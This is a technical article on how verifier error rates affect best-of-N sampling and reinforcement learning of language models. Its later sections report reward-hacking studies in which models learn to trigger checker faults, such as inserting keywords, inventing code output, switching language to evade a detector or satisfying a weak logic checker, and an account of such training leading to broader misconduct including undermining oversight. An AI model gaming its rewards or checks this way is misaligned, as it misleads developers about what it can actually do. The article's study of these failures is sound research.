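Error rates can sometimes be bounded without assuming independence. Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, start from the fact that when several verdicts can't all be true, at least one is wrong. The three checkers with agreements of 74%, 66% and 62% fail to reach a unanimous verdict on 49% of responses. Their error rates must therefore add up to at least 49%, an average of at least 16% each. There is no useful upper limit, because they might all be wrong whenever they agree.

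One-sided checkers, which make only one kind of error, give much better bounds, although they make the agreement method unreliable. The true score is at least the acceptance rate of a sound checker, which accepts no wrong responses, and at most that of a complete checker, which rejects no correct ones. If a strict matcher known to be sound accepts 48% of responses and a complete checker accepts 71%, the true score is between 48% and 71%, however their errors are related. An expert needs to review only the 23% of responses on which they disagree.

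Responses that are almost certainly wrong can also be used to estimate a range for the false-positive rate. Suppose a weak model attempts problems so hard that it could solve at most 1% of them, and the checker accepts 3% of its responses. At least two-thirds of the accepted responses must be false positives, so the false-positive rate on this model's responses is between 2.0% and 3.0%. The rate may be different for a stronger model, whose mistakes are likely to be more convincing.

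### When the expert is wrong

When these methods use human labels, most treat them as correct. Human reviewers also make mistakes, and the maintainers in METR's study approved only 68% of patches that their projects had already merged.

Errors in the labels can inflate a checker's measured error rate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses are correct and a perfect checker accepts exactly those. Reviewers mislabel 10% of the correct responses and 10% of the wrong ones, so they mark 180 correct responses and 80 wrong ones as correct. The checker rejects 80 of these 260, which gives it an apparent false-negative rate of 31%. Hui and Walter mention a medical example in which treating a physician's diagnosis as correct inflated a computer's measured errors.

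If the reviewers make the same mistakes as the checker, the checker instead looks more accurate than it is. This can happen when reviewers see the checker's verdict before deciding. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the judge's verdict, and the paper acknowledges that this would pull the labels towards that verdict. Hiding the verdict removes that influence, but reviewers and checkers can still miss the same subtle faults.

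A developer can treat the reviewer as another imperfect checker and estimate the reviewer's error rates with Hui and Walter's method. The method still assumes that every response is either correct or wrong. Adding reviewers would not have settled the patches that Wang and colleagues left undecided unless someone had first decided what the vague bug reports required.

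## What do a checker's error rates do to filtering and to training?

A developer can use a checker's estimated error rates to predict how well it will work as a filter. Suppose a model solves a hard task 5% of the time, and the checker rejects 40% of correct responses and accepts 2% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 responses, 50 are correct and 950 are wrong, so the checker accepts 30 correct responses and 19 wrong ones. If the model keeps trying until the checker accepts a response, that response has a 30 in 49, or 61%, chance of being correct.

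### Sampling until one passes

For a task that the model solves with probability p,

accuracy of the accepted response = p(1 − FNR) / ( p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR )

where FNR and FPR are the false-negative and false-positive rates. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, point out that this is the checker's precision on the task. The number of samples doesn't appear in the formula, because a further sample replaces a response that the checker rejected, never one that it accepted.

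The average number of samples needed is 1 divided by the acceptance rate, or about 20 in the example. With no false positives, the search would take about 33 samples and always end with a correct response. False negatives make the search longer, but they lower accuracy only if the checker also has false positives, because they reduce the number of correct responses accepted but not the number of wrong ones. Without its false negatives, the checker in the example would reach 72% accuracy instead of 61%.

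Developers usually limit sampling to N responses. If the checker accepts a fraction s of responses, the chance of ending with a correct one is precision × (1 − (1 − s)^N). In the example, this chance is 20% for 8 samples and 61% for 100. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) extends the formula to mixtures of several models and shows that false positives lower the chance by at most N × the false-positive rate. With a rate of 0.1% and ten samples, the loss is at most one percentage point, so an unsound checker can look perfect in a small trial.

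### When more samples do harm

Extra samples can also lower the average quality of accepted responses when tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the same checker grades equal numbers of hard tasks, which the model solves 5% of the time, and easier tasks, which it solves 50% of the time. The developer submits the first accepted response to each task, if there is one. A correct submission earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4.

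| Samples allowed per task | Tasks with a correct submission | Tasks with a wrong submission | Share of submissions that are wrong | Points per 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.5% | 1.5% | 8.1% | 10.7 |
| 6 | 51.1% | 6.5% | 11.3% | 25.2 |
| 20 | 67.8% | 13.9% | 17.0% | 12.2 |
| No limit | 79.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% | −5.0 |

Precision on each kind of task stays the same as the limit on samples rises. But the first few samples produce submissions for most of the easier tasks, so later samples mainly add submissions for hard tasks, where precision is lower. Six samples is the best limit here, though a leaderboard that ignored wrong submissions would show scores improving all the way down the table.

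The same thing happens when a developer collects training examples. If the developer takes an equal number of samples per task and keeps every response the checker accepts, 8.1% of the collected responses are wrong, and 86% of all the responses come from the easier tasks. If the developer instead samples until every task has one accepted response, the collection is balanced across tasks, but 21.0% of the responses are wrong.

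Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this effect on HumanEval in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They generated 200 programs per task, took the first to pass the original tests, and used the much larger EvalPlus test suites to decide whether it was correct. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best limit was five samples or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they compared. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero samples. Wrong submissions rose steeply with the number of samples for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

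They also found that some weaker models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many samples they took, because even their accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts. Iyengar finds that on HumanEval+, MBPP+ and CodeContests, the tests accept a larger share of wrong programs from stronger models than from weaker ones. The weaker models' accepted programs are therefore presumably correct less often because these models write fewer correct programs in the first place.

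### Choosing by score

Some checkers return a score, and the developer either samples until a response reaches a threshold or takes the highest-scoring of N responses. Raising the threshold usually lowers the false-positive rate and raises the false-negative rate. Dorner and colleagues prove that, as sampling increases, both methods approach the same accuracy. If some threshold accepts correct responses and no wrong ones, that limit is 100%. Otherwise, it depends on the ratio of the checker's acceptance rates for correct and wrong responses as the threshold rises.

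Small samples give almost no information about those thresholds, so they can't show how a method will do with more samples. When Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B scored answers to GSM8K problems, the two judges gave the same accuracy with few samples but different accuracy with more. Dorner and colleagues prove that any early results are compatible with an eventual accuracy of 0% or 100%. Taking the highest-scoring answer from more samples never lowers accuracy if a higher score always means a higher chance of being correct, but it can when some wrong answers get the very highest scores.

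A majority vote can lower precision because judges share mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of wrong answers on MATH-500 were accepted by at least six of eight judges. With enough samples, the vote lowers precision whenever it raises the ratio of the false-positive rate to the share of correct responses accepted. This condition held on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

### How errors enter the training signal

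Reinforcement learning also uses sampled responses and a checker's verdicts, but random errors can partly average out over many updates. The usual name for the four-step method described at the start is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Each response gets a value called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Let c be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. If the errors are random, the equation behind the Rogan–Gladen correction also holds for a single response:

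expected reward = FPR + J × c

The group's expected average is FPR + J × (share of the group that is correct). Subtracting it cancels the false-positive rate:

expected (reward − group average) = J × (c − share of the group that is correct)

Random errors shrink the expected signal by a factor of J, which is 1 for a perfect checker, without changing the signal's direction. If two responses in a group of eight are correct, a perfect checker gives each of them +0.75 and each of the others −0.25 before the division. With a J of 0.58, the averages are +0.44 and −0.15.

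Dividing by the standard deviation complicates this, because a checker's errors change the standard deviation as well as J. Rad and colleagues show that the gap between the expected advantages of correct and wrong responses is J/σ, where σ = √(q(1 − q)) and q is the checker's acceptance rate. The next table gives this gap for two checkers that both have a J of 0.8, assuming large groups.

| Model solves the task | Perfect checker | Only false positives (20%) | Only false negatives (20%) |
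|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of the time | 4.59 | 1.87 | 4.08 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.63 | 1.63 |
| 95% | 4.59 | 4.08 | 1.87 |

On a hard task, rewards are rare, so σ is small and dividing by it magnifies each reward. False positives make rewards common and remove most of that magnification. False negatives have the same effect on an easy task because they make failures common. Training speed can therefore differ greatly between two checkers with equal J.

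### A hard task with eight samples

If training on the 5% task uses groups of eight responses and all eight get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

| | Perfect checker | 40% false negatives | 40% false negatives, 2% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that any response earns a reward | 34% | 22% | 33% |
| Share of rewarded responses that are wrong | 0% | 0% | 39% |
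| Youden's J | 1 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Gap in expected advantage (large groups) | 4.59 | 3.52 | 2.69 |

The false positives barely change J, but they reduce the gap by about a quarter. They also make rewards almost as frequent as they would be under a perfect checker, so a developer who watched only the rewards would see little sign of trouble. In a bad group, the checker might reject the only correct response and accept one wrong response, giving the wrong response an advantage of +2.65 and the correct one −0.38.

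Sampling more responses can make up for the false negatives. With 14 responses per group instead of eight, the chance of a reward under the checker with no false positives returns to about 34%. But no group size changes the 39%, for the same reason that further sampling doesn't improve a filter's precision.

### Slower learning, or worse results?

Rad and colleagues use the gap to predict how training proceeds. They treat responses to a task as either good or bad and ignore complications such as limits on the size of each update. If w is the share of bad responses, then

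speed at which w falls ∝ (J/σ) × w²(1 − w)²

Accuracy rises towards 100% when J is above 0, has no systematic trend when J is 0, and falls towards zero when J is below 0. Random errors that leave J above 0 therefore change how long learning takes but not where it ends. The model must already solve the task occasionally, because training can't raise a response's probability from zero.

An experiment tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with errors deliberately added to the verdicts. As predicted, accuracy on separate tasks rose when J was above 0 and fell when it was below, with the boundary close to 0.

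This result differs from the ceiling on filtering because the checker's errors arise differently. Rad and colleagues assume that the checker errs at random, independently each time, so a wrong response that earns a reward once will usually fail later. A real test suite that accepts a program returning the last element of a list will accept it every time. That program earns as much reward as a correct one, so the reward does not steer the model toward the correct one. For a checker with fixed verdicts like this, Dorner and colleagues prove that the best possible outcome of a common kind of reinforcement learning approaches what sampling until acceptance would give.

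False positives also lowered the final score more than false negatives did at equal J in the Python experiments. Gupta and Joshi report that, at a J of 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when the errors were mostly false negatives and 14.6 when they were mostly false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. The formula for the gap may explain this, because false positives enlarge σ most when correct responses are rare, and most responses are wrong at scores like these.

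Later in training, the balance should reverse. According to Rad and colleagues, the remaining error eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/time if the checker has any false negatives, and to 1/time² if it has none. Reducing the error tenfold then takes about ten times as long with false negatives and about three times as long without them.

### Experiments with flipped rewards

Some models improve even when many of their rewards are randomly wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500 even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, which leaves a J of only 0.2. With correct rewards it reached 75.85%. Part of the improvement may have little to do with mathematics, since a starting score below 5% suggests that the model was failing at something simpler, such as the answer format. Llama-3.1-8B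 was less robust and collapsed with 30% of rewards reversed, when J was still 0.4.

The harm also depends on how the errors are distributed. In another study that Gupta and Joshi describe, reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, but reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. One likely reason involves groups in which every response is wrong. Reversing all the rewards in such a group gives every response the same reward, so every advantage is still zero. Reversing 10% of individual rewards creates a 57% chance that at least one wrong response in a group of eight gets a reward, and that response usually gets a large positive advantage.

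El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses. According to Gupta and Joshi, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending heavily on the model. Training ran for a fixed number of passes over the data, so a model that learned more slowly also finished with a lower score. The researchers also turned off clipping, which limits how far one update can change the probability of each piece of text. Turning it back on in a short test recovered about 6 points.

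Their training also included a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from its starting behaviour. With this penalty, errors can lower the final accuracy even if training continues indefinitely. In a version without the division by the standard deviation, the optimum multiplies the starting odds of a correct response by e^(J/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model initially solves a task 5% of the time, the optimum at β = 0.2 is 89% accuracy with a perfect checker (J = 1) but only 39% with J = 0.5. At β = 0.05, both are above 99%, so the effect of errors depends on the strength of the penalty.

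*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tests whether more computation can make up for checker errors. The researchers trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with injected false positives and false negatives, and varied the number of responses per question. More responses brought sharply diminishing returns and did not close the gap in accuracy. This is strong evidence that sampling more responses per question does not make up for checker errors. It is weaker evidence against Rad and colleagues, whose theory predicts recovery after more training steps and gives no reason to expect more responses per question to restore J.

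In the GSM8K experiments, accuracy fell faster with false negatives than with false positives, the opposite of the result on Python tasks. Both results could be right, because the formula for the gap predicts that false negatives do more harm when models solve more than half of the problems, as they may have on GSM8K. Nobody appears to have tested this by varying only the difficulty of the tasks.

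### Correcting the training signal

If a developer knows the error rates, the training program can adjust for them. Cai and colleagues propose two methods. The backward correction replaces each reward with

corrected reward = (reward − FPR) / J

The Rogan–Gladen formula can be applied to a single verdict, scored 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected, by subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by J, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, J is 0.7, so an accepted response gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14. Correct responses then average 1 and wrong ones average 0. The method requires both error rates, and when J is small, the division makes individual rewards very large and erratic.

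The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). It gives an accepted response a weight of FNR and a rejected response a weight of FNR − 1, which are +0.2 and −0.8 in the example. Correct responses have an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong ones have an average weight of 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. On average, training therefore directly lowers the probability of wrong responses only, and correct ones become more probable because the probabilities must add up to 1.

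GRPO's normalisation would cancel both the backward and forward corrections. The backward correction subtracts a constant from every reward and divides by another, and the forward weights are the original rewards minus a constant, 1 − FNR. Neither change affects the normalised advantages. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly, in place of the normalised ones, which makes it hard to tell why their methods work. Under random errors, the uncorrected signal already points in the right direction on average, so some of the benefit may come from dropping the normalisation. For example, a group with no accepted responses now produces an update. None of the five conditions in their test with artificial errors uses uncorrected rewards without normalisation, which would separate the two effects.

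The researchers tested the forward correction with a real rule-based checker, using TinyV to estimate the checker's false-negative rate. The correction modestly improved the average scores of all four models on six mathematics tests, by 1.4 to 2.4 points compared with uncorrected rules. When the researchers supplied incorrect error rates, performance with the forward correction hardly changed, while performance with the backward correction fell as they overstated the rates.

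That tolerance is useful because the estimate can be far off on hard problems. It treats an answer as correct if either the rules or TinyV accepts it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the rules accept 85 of those and no wrong ones. At the rates reported earlier, TinyV would accept about 14 of the 15 correct answers that the rules rejected, but also 27 of the 900 wrong ones. The estimated false-negative rate would be (14 + 27) / (85 + 14 + 27), or 33%, when the true rate is 15%.

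Both methods also assume that errors are random. Cai and colleagues tested a milder violation of this assumption, in which the false-negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, with a false-positive rate of 20% throughout. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.3 before training, 17.6 after training on the uncorrected rewards, and 31.2 and 31.9 with the backward and forward corrections. The drop to 17.6 is a problem for the "rate, not fate" prediction, because J was at least 0.35 for every format. Although the forward correction worked here, it failed on the wrong answer keys described earlier. Gupta and Joshi say that nobody has tested either method on false positives that a model can learn to produce.

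### When random rewards seem to work

Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Random rewards have a J of 0, so the model should have learned nothing from them. Gupta and Joshi note that the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025, and that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. They describe three competing explanations for these results.

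Shao and colleagues attribute the gains from random rewards to clipping, which typically lets an update raise the probability of a word piece by at most 20% of its current value. A word piece with a probability of 2% can rise only to 2.4%, but one with a probability of 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. Random rewards could therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. For Qwen2.5-Math, that includes code-style reasoning, which happens to help on these problems.

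Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest for 54.60% of the problems, compared with 3.80% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. This is good evidence that memorisation affects the scores, though it doesn't explain how random rewards bring out the memorised material.

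A third group argues that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and that the outcome depends instead on how strong the model already is. They also found gains in models outside the Qwen family, which are hard to account for with any explanation specific to Qwen. The studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models, so the dispute remains open.

Qwen models may improve whatever the rewards, which also limits what we can conclude from the other experiments. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use a Qwen model. Lv and colleagues' most striking result also came from a Qwen model, on MATH-500. In that experiment, at least, the improvement depended on the information left in the rewards, because the model didn't learn when they reversed the rewards for half of the questions, which makes J zero.

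## What happens when a model can learn to trigger the error?

Random errors partly average out because nothing the model writes can affect them. A systematic error depends on a feature of the task or the response, so training can make it more or less common. Suppose a checker's only mistake is to accept wrong responses that contain a certain phrase, and 1% of the model's wrong responses contain it. Measured before training, the checker has a false-positive rate of 1% and a Youden's J of 0.99. But a wrong response with the phrase earns the same reward as a correct one, so training makes the phrase more common. Once every response contains it, the same checker has a false-positive rate of 100% and a J of 0.

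Systematic false negatives tend to become rarer instead. If the checker rejects correct answers in one format, the model gets more reward for using other formats, so it gradually stops using the rejected one.

### Four outcomes in a controlled experiment

Egashira and colleagues studied this by adding errors to an otherwise exact checker. The models had to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can calculate every answer, so the researchers could track the models' true accuracy as well as their reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four responses per problem. Without the added errors, accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

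The researchers distinguish four outcomes. In ideal training, the checker makes almost no errors. In delayed training, accuracy lags behind the ideal but ends at a similar level. In a plateau, accuracy rises and then stalls at a lower level. In a collapse, accuracy eventually falls, sometimes almost to zero. The table shows how often the trained models were right on 500 new problems.

| Error built into the checker | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
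|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | ideal |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | delayed |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | delayed |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | delayed |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | plateau |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | plateau |
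| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | collapse |

"Delayed" understates the shortfall in some of these runs. With half of its correct answers rejected at random, OLMo was still 13.5 points short of the ideal after 500 steps.

The systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because only correct answers earned a reward, and the model could get that reward by changing how it wrote them. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English. At first the false-negative rate was close to 100%, so the models had almost nothing to learn from. Then Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo found a way around the language detector, and both began to improve at arithmetic.

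Accuracy plateaus when the checker accepts near misses. Once all four answers to a problem fall within the tolerance, they get the same reward, so training no longer pushes the model from close answers to exact ones. The false-positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50, so the remaining 450 steps taught the model little. Accuracy didn't collapse, because learning to get close doesn't conflict with learning to get the exact answer.

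The researchers then made the checker stricter, so that it accepted near misses only above the right answer, or only below it. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted and lowered its error rate at the start of training, but training with it gave worse results, especially for OLMo. A one-sided tolerance probably teaches the model to guess consistently high or low.

### Why one keyword does more damage than another

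The checker that accepted "Certainly" had the same kind of fault as the one that accepted "python", but the models trained with them behaved differently. Models trained with the first checker opened their responses with "Certainly" and then mostly did the arithmetic correctly. Models trained with the second wrote Python code, which they couldn't run, and invented its output. For the sum above, one such response gave −33.054, when the right answer is 79.637.

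Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that an exact checker would give to the responses containing a phrase. Suppose 20% of all responses to a problem are right, so the standard deviation is 0.4. If 40% of the responses with the phrase are right, its conditional advantage is (0.4 − 0.2) / 0.4 = +0.5. If only 4% of them are right, the conditional advantage is −0.4.

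Each of about 60 OLMo training runs used a checker that accepted any response containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern.

| Phrase | Share of responses with it at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

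The first two phrases usually appear in correct work, so they spread along with it and cause a plateau, even when they are fairly rare at the start. The last two appear more often in wrong responses, and their effect depends on how common they are. "Let me verify" was rare enough that the model learned to solve the problems without it, but "Reason step by" was common enough to spread through its responses, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

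The outcome also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python", so that fault had no effect on it. But when the checker accepted near misses, this model collapsed at every tolerance except the tightest, while the other two only plateaued.

A fault that works only some of the time is less dangerous. When the checker accepted "python" responses 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the models did not exploit the fault. This may be because a model gets more reward by solving 90% of the problems honestly than by using a keyword that works 80% of the time.

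### Occasional checks by a trusted checker

A developer who can't run an accurate checker at every step might still run one occasionally. Egashira and colleagues tested this by alternating between the faulty checker and the exact one. Using the exact checker once every 10 steps was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. It only slowed the collapse caused by "python", and preventing that collapse took an exact check every second step.

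The exact checks usually did not stop the model from using the keyword. The model learned to combine it with correct arithmetic, because both checkers rewarded that. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so the model learned only from the steps with the exact checker.

These results held across three random seeds and, with small differences, with two other training algorithms. A 32-billion-parameter model trained for 250 steps showed the same pattern. But each artificial fault was a single rule that worked on every problem, and the faults of real checkers may be harder for a model to exploit.

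### Weak tests that did little harm

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the errors of a real test suite. MBPP contains short Python tasks with about three tests each, and an extended version, MBPP+, adds about 105 more per task. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 tasks, using either the original tests or the extra ones as the reward and keeping everything else the same. Each version had five runs of 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the main comparison, publicly fixing the method and the criterion for success before seeing the results.

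The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward than those trained on the stricter reward. On 292 other tasks, marked with extra tests, they scored 0.20 points lower. The 90% confidence interval for this gap runs from −0.42 to +0.74 points, well within the 1.5 points that Zhang had set as the limit for a harmless effect. The higher reward therefore reflected easier marking, with no measurable change in what the models could do.

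The false positives also didn't become more common. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang reviewed all 2,821 of these programs and judged 47.6% to be wrong. Most of the others had failed because of faults in the extra tests or in how they were run.

Training seems to have rewarded mistakes the model was already making rather than teaching it new ones. Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the untrained model and noted the tasks whose tests accepted any wrong ones. On those tasks, 45.9% of the programs rewarded in training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. The untrained models usually made the same characteristic mistakes as the trained ones. On the task with the most persistent false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one that passed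 the tests.

This result is limited because both versions of training improved scores on the other tasks by only about two to three points, so there was little learning for the false positives to disrupt. The models were also small. Zhang repeated the experiment with two other small models, ran them for 800 steps, and still found no increase in the share of false positives. For one of the two, however, a four-point rise could easily have gone undetected.

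### A logic checker that models learned to satisfy

In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found a real checker that a model learned to exploit. Each task describes some trains, labels them eastbound or westbound, and asks for a general rule that explains the labels. The checker only tests whether the answer gives every train in the task the right label, so an answer can pass without stating a general rule. A stricter checker also tests the answer on an equivalent version of the task, where only a general rule still works.

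The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, one with each checker, and scored both with both checkers. In the run with the weaker checker, the two scores rose together until about step 250, so an audit at step 200 would have found almost nothing wrong. After that, the weaker checker's score kept rising while the stricter one's levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. In the run with the stricter checker, the gap stayed close to zero.

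Helff and colleagues also tested released models on 1,000 of these tasks. Olmo-3-32B never gave an answer that only the weaker checker accepted, but Olmo-3.1-32B, which had more reinforcement learning, gave such answers on 13 tasks. GPT-5 mini gave them on none at its lowest reasoning setting and on more than 80 at its highest, mostly on the harder tasks. The two training runs are better evidence of the cause, because the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models. However, there was only one run with each checker.

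### What reconciles these results

The most likely explanation is that only some checker errors can be exploited on many tasks. The logic checker's weakness was the same on every task, like the keywords in the arithmetic experiment, so a model that learned to exploit it once could do so everywhere. Each of MBPP's weak tests lets through mistakes on only one task, and a wrong program that passes there is usually useless on the next. Within a group, a false positive also earns the same reward as a correct program, so the reward doesn't favour the wrong program.

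Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from their survey that the harm depends less on how often an error occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. Comparing the Olmo model with Zhang's models isn't a clean test of this, because the Olmo model was about five times the size and worked on a different kind of task.

A model's earlier training can affect whether it finds an exploitable error. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that even a small share of bad examples in earlier training made models much more likely to exploit a faulty coding reward. Gupta and Joshi report that 1.2% of the examples contained exploits. Two of the six models that had seen them began exploiting the reward within 100 steps, and their true performance collapsed. Two of the eight models that had not seen such examples also learned to exploit it, but their performance only plateaued. These rates are too close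 to show that the examples made exploitation more likely across models in general, but the damage was clearly worse in the models that had seen them.

### Effects beyond the task

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a model that had learned to exploit faulty rewards on coding tasks later also misbehaved in unrelated situations. Jose and Stastny (2026) write in *Shallow Beliefs* that models trained this way may reason about harmful goals, cooperate with malicious users and try to undermine human oversight.

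Anthropic's researchers had given the model hints about the exploits, so the result doesn't show how often a model would find them on its own. The spread to other misconduct also depended on the wording of the training prompt. When the prompt described exploiting the reward as acceptable, the model still exploited it, but the other misconduct largely disappeared. Jose and Stastny reproduced both findings with Llama-3.3-70B, an open model. Another outside team changed the prompt but saw no measurable benefit in the models it tested.

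Jose and Stastny's set-up was far from ordinary training. They deliberately made the tests wrong, so correct code could not earn the reward, and they measured misconduct in staged scenarios graded by another language model. In one variation, they first trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented such exploits as acceptable. Its answers about the exploits were then favourable, but after reinforcement learning it misbehaved more than a model that had not seen the documents.

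Other papers report similar findings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes models that learned low-stakes exploits from examples, then found new exploits in other settings and sometimes misbehaved more broadly. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) cites a study in which reinforcement learning made open models misbehave broadly even when the reward looked harmless. It is less clear whether ordinary weak tests carry this risk. Zhang describes the false positives on MBPP as honest mistakes, and the experiment did not test for broader misbehavior.

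### Should a reward be sound or complete?

A developer who can't get a checker that is both sound and complete should usually choose a sound but incomplete one as the reward. A sound checker rewards only correct responses, while a complete but unsound one can, in the worst case, let a model earn a reward every time without solving anything. The model can also often reduce how often a sound checker rejects correct answers by changing how it writes them, as it did in the arithmetic experiment.

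Gupta and Joshi note that researchers disagree about whether to aim for high precision or a high J. J is a reasonable guide when errors are random. But if the model can learn to trigger false positives, a high value of either, measured before training, offers little protection. The checker at the start of this section had a J of 0.99, and its precision could have been just as high.

A sound checker is a poor choice if it rejects a whole class of correct answers. Suppose an answer matcher can't parse sets. Every response to a problem whose answer is a set gets a reward of 0, so the model learns nothing from that problem however many times it tries. If the answer can take another form, the model may learn to use that form, but the developer may not want it. For example, a model that answers in Chinese to satisfy a checker is less useful to English-speaking users, even though it has learned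 more arithmetic.

False negatives also do more harm when tasks are so hard that the model rarely earns a reward. If a model solves a task 1% of the time and the checker rejects nine in ten correct responses, only 0.8% of groups of eight responses earn any reward, compared with 7.7% under a perfect checker.

Xu and colleagues measured a milder version of this problem while training a model on difficult mathematics problems, with eight responses to each. Early in training, the rule-based checker found no correct response to about 50% of the problems. When language models re-marked the responses, that share fell to 35%. So three in ten of the problems that seemed to offer nothing to learn from had a correct response that the checker had rejected.

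Switching to a complete but unsound checker doesn't necessarily help on such tasks. Suppose the model solves 1% of them and the checker accepts every correct response and 2% of wrong ones. About two-thirds of the rewards then go to wrong responses. If the errors are random, the model can still learn, since J is 0.98. If the false positives share a feature that the model can reproduce, the model will probably learn to produce that feature long before it learns to solve the task. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models learned to exploit their checker most readily when rewards for correct responses were scarce.

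The unsound checker is therefore better mainly when the sound one would reject nearly everything and the unsound one's false positives, as on MBPP, don't carry over from one task to another. Adding trusted checks every few steps makes the unsound checker safer. If either condition fails, it is probably better to keep the sound checker and extend it to handle more forms of answer, or to start with easier tasks that the model can sometimes solve.
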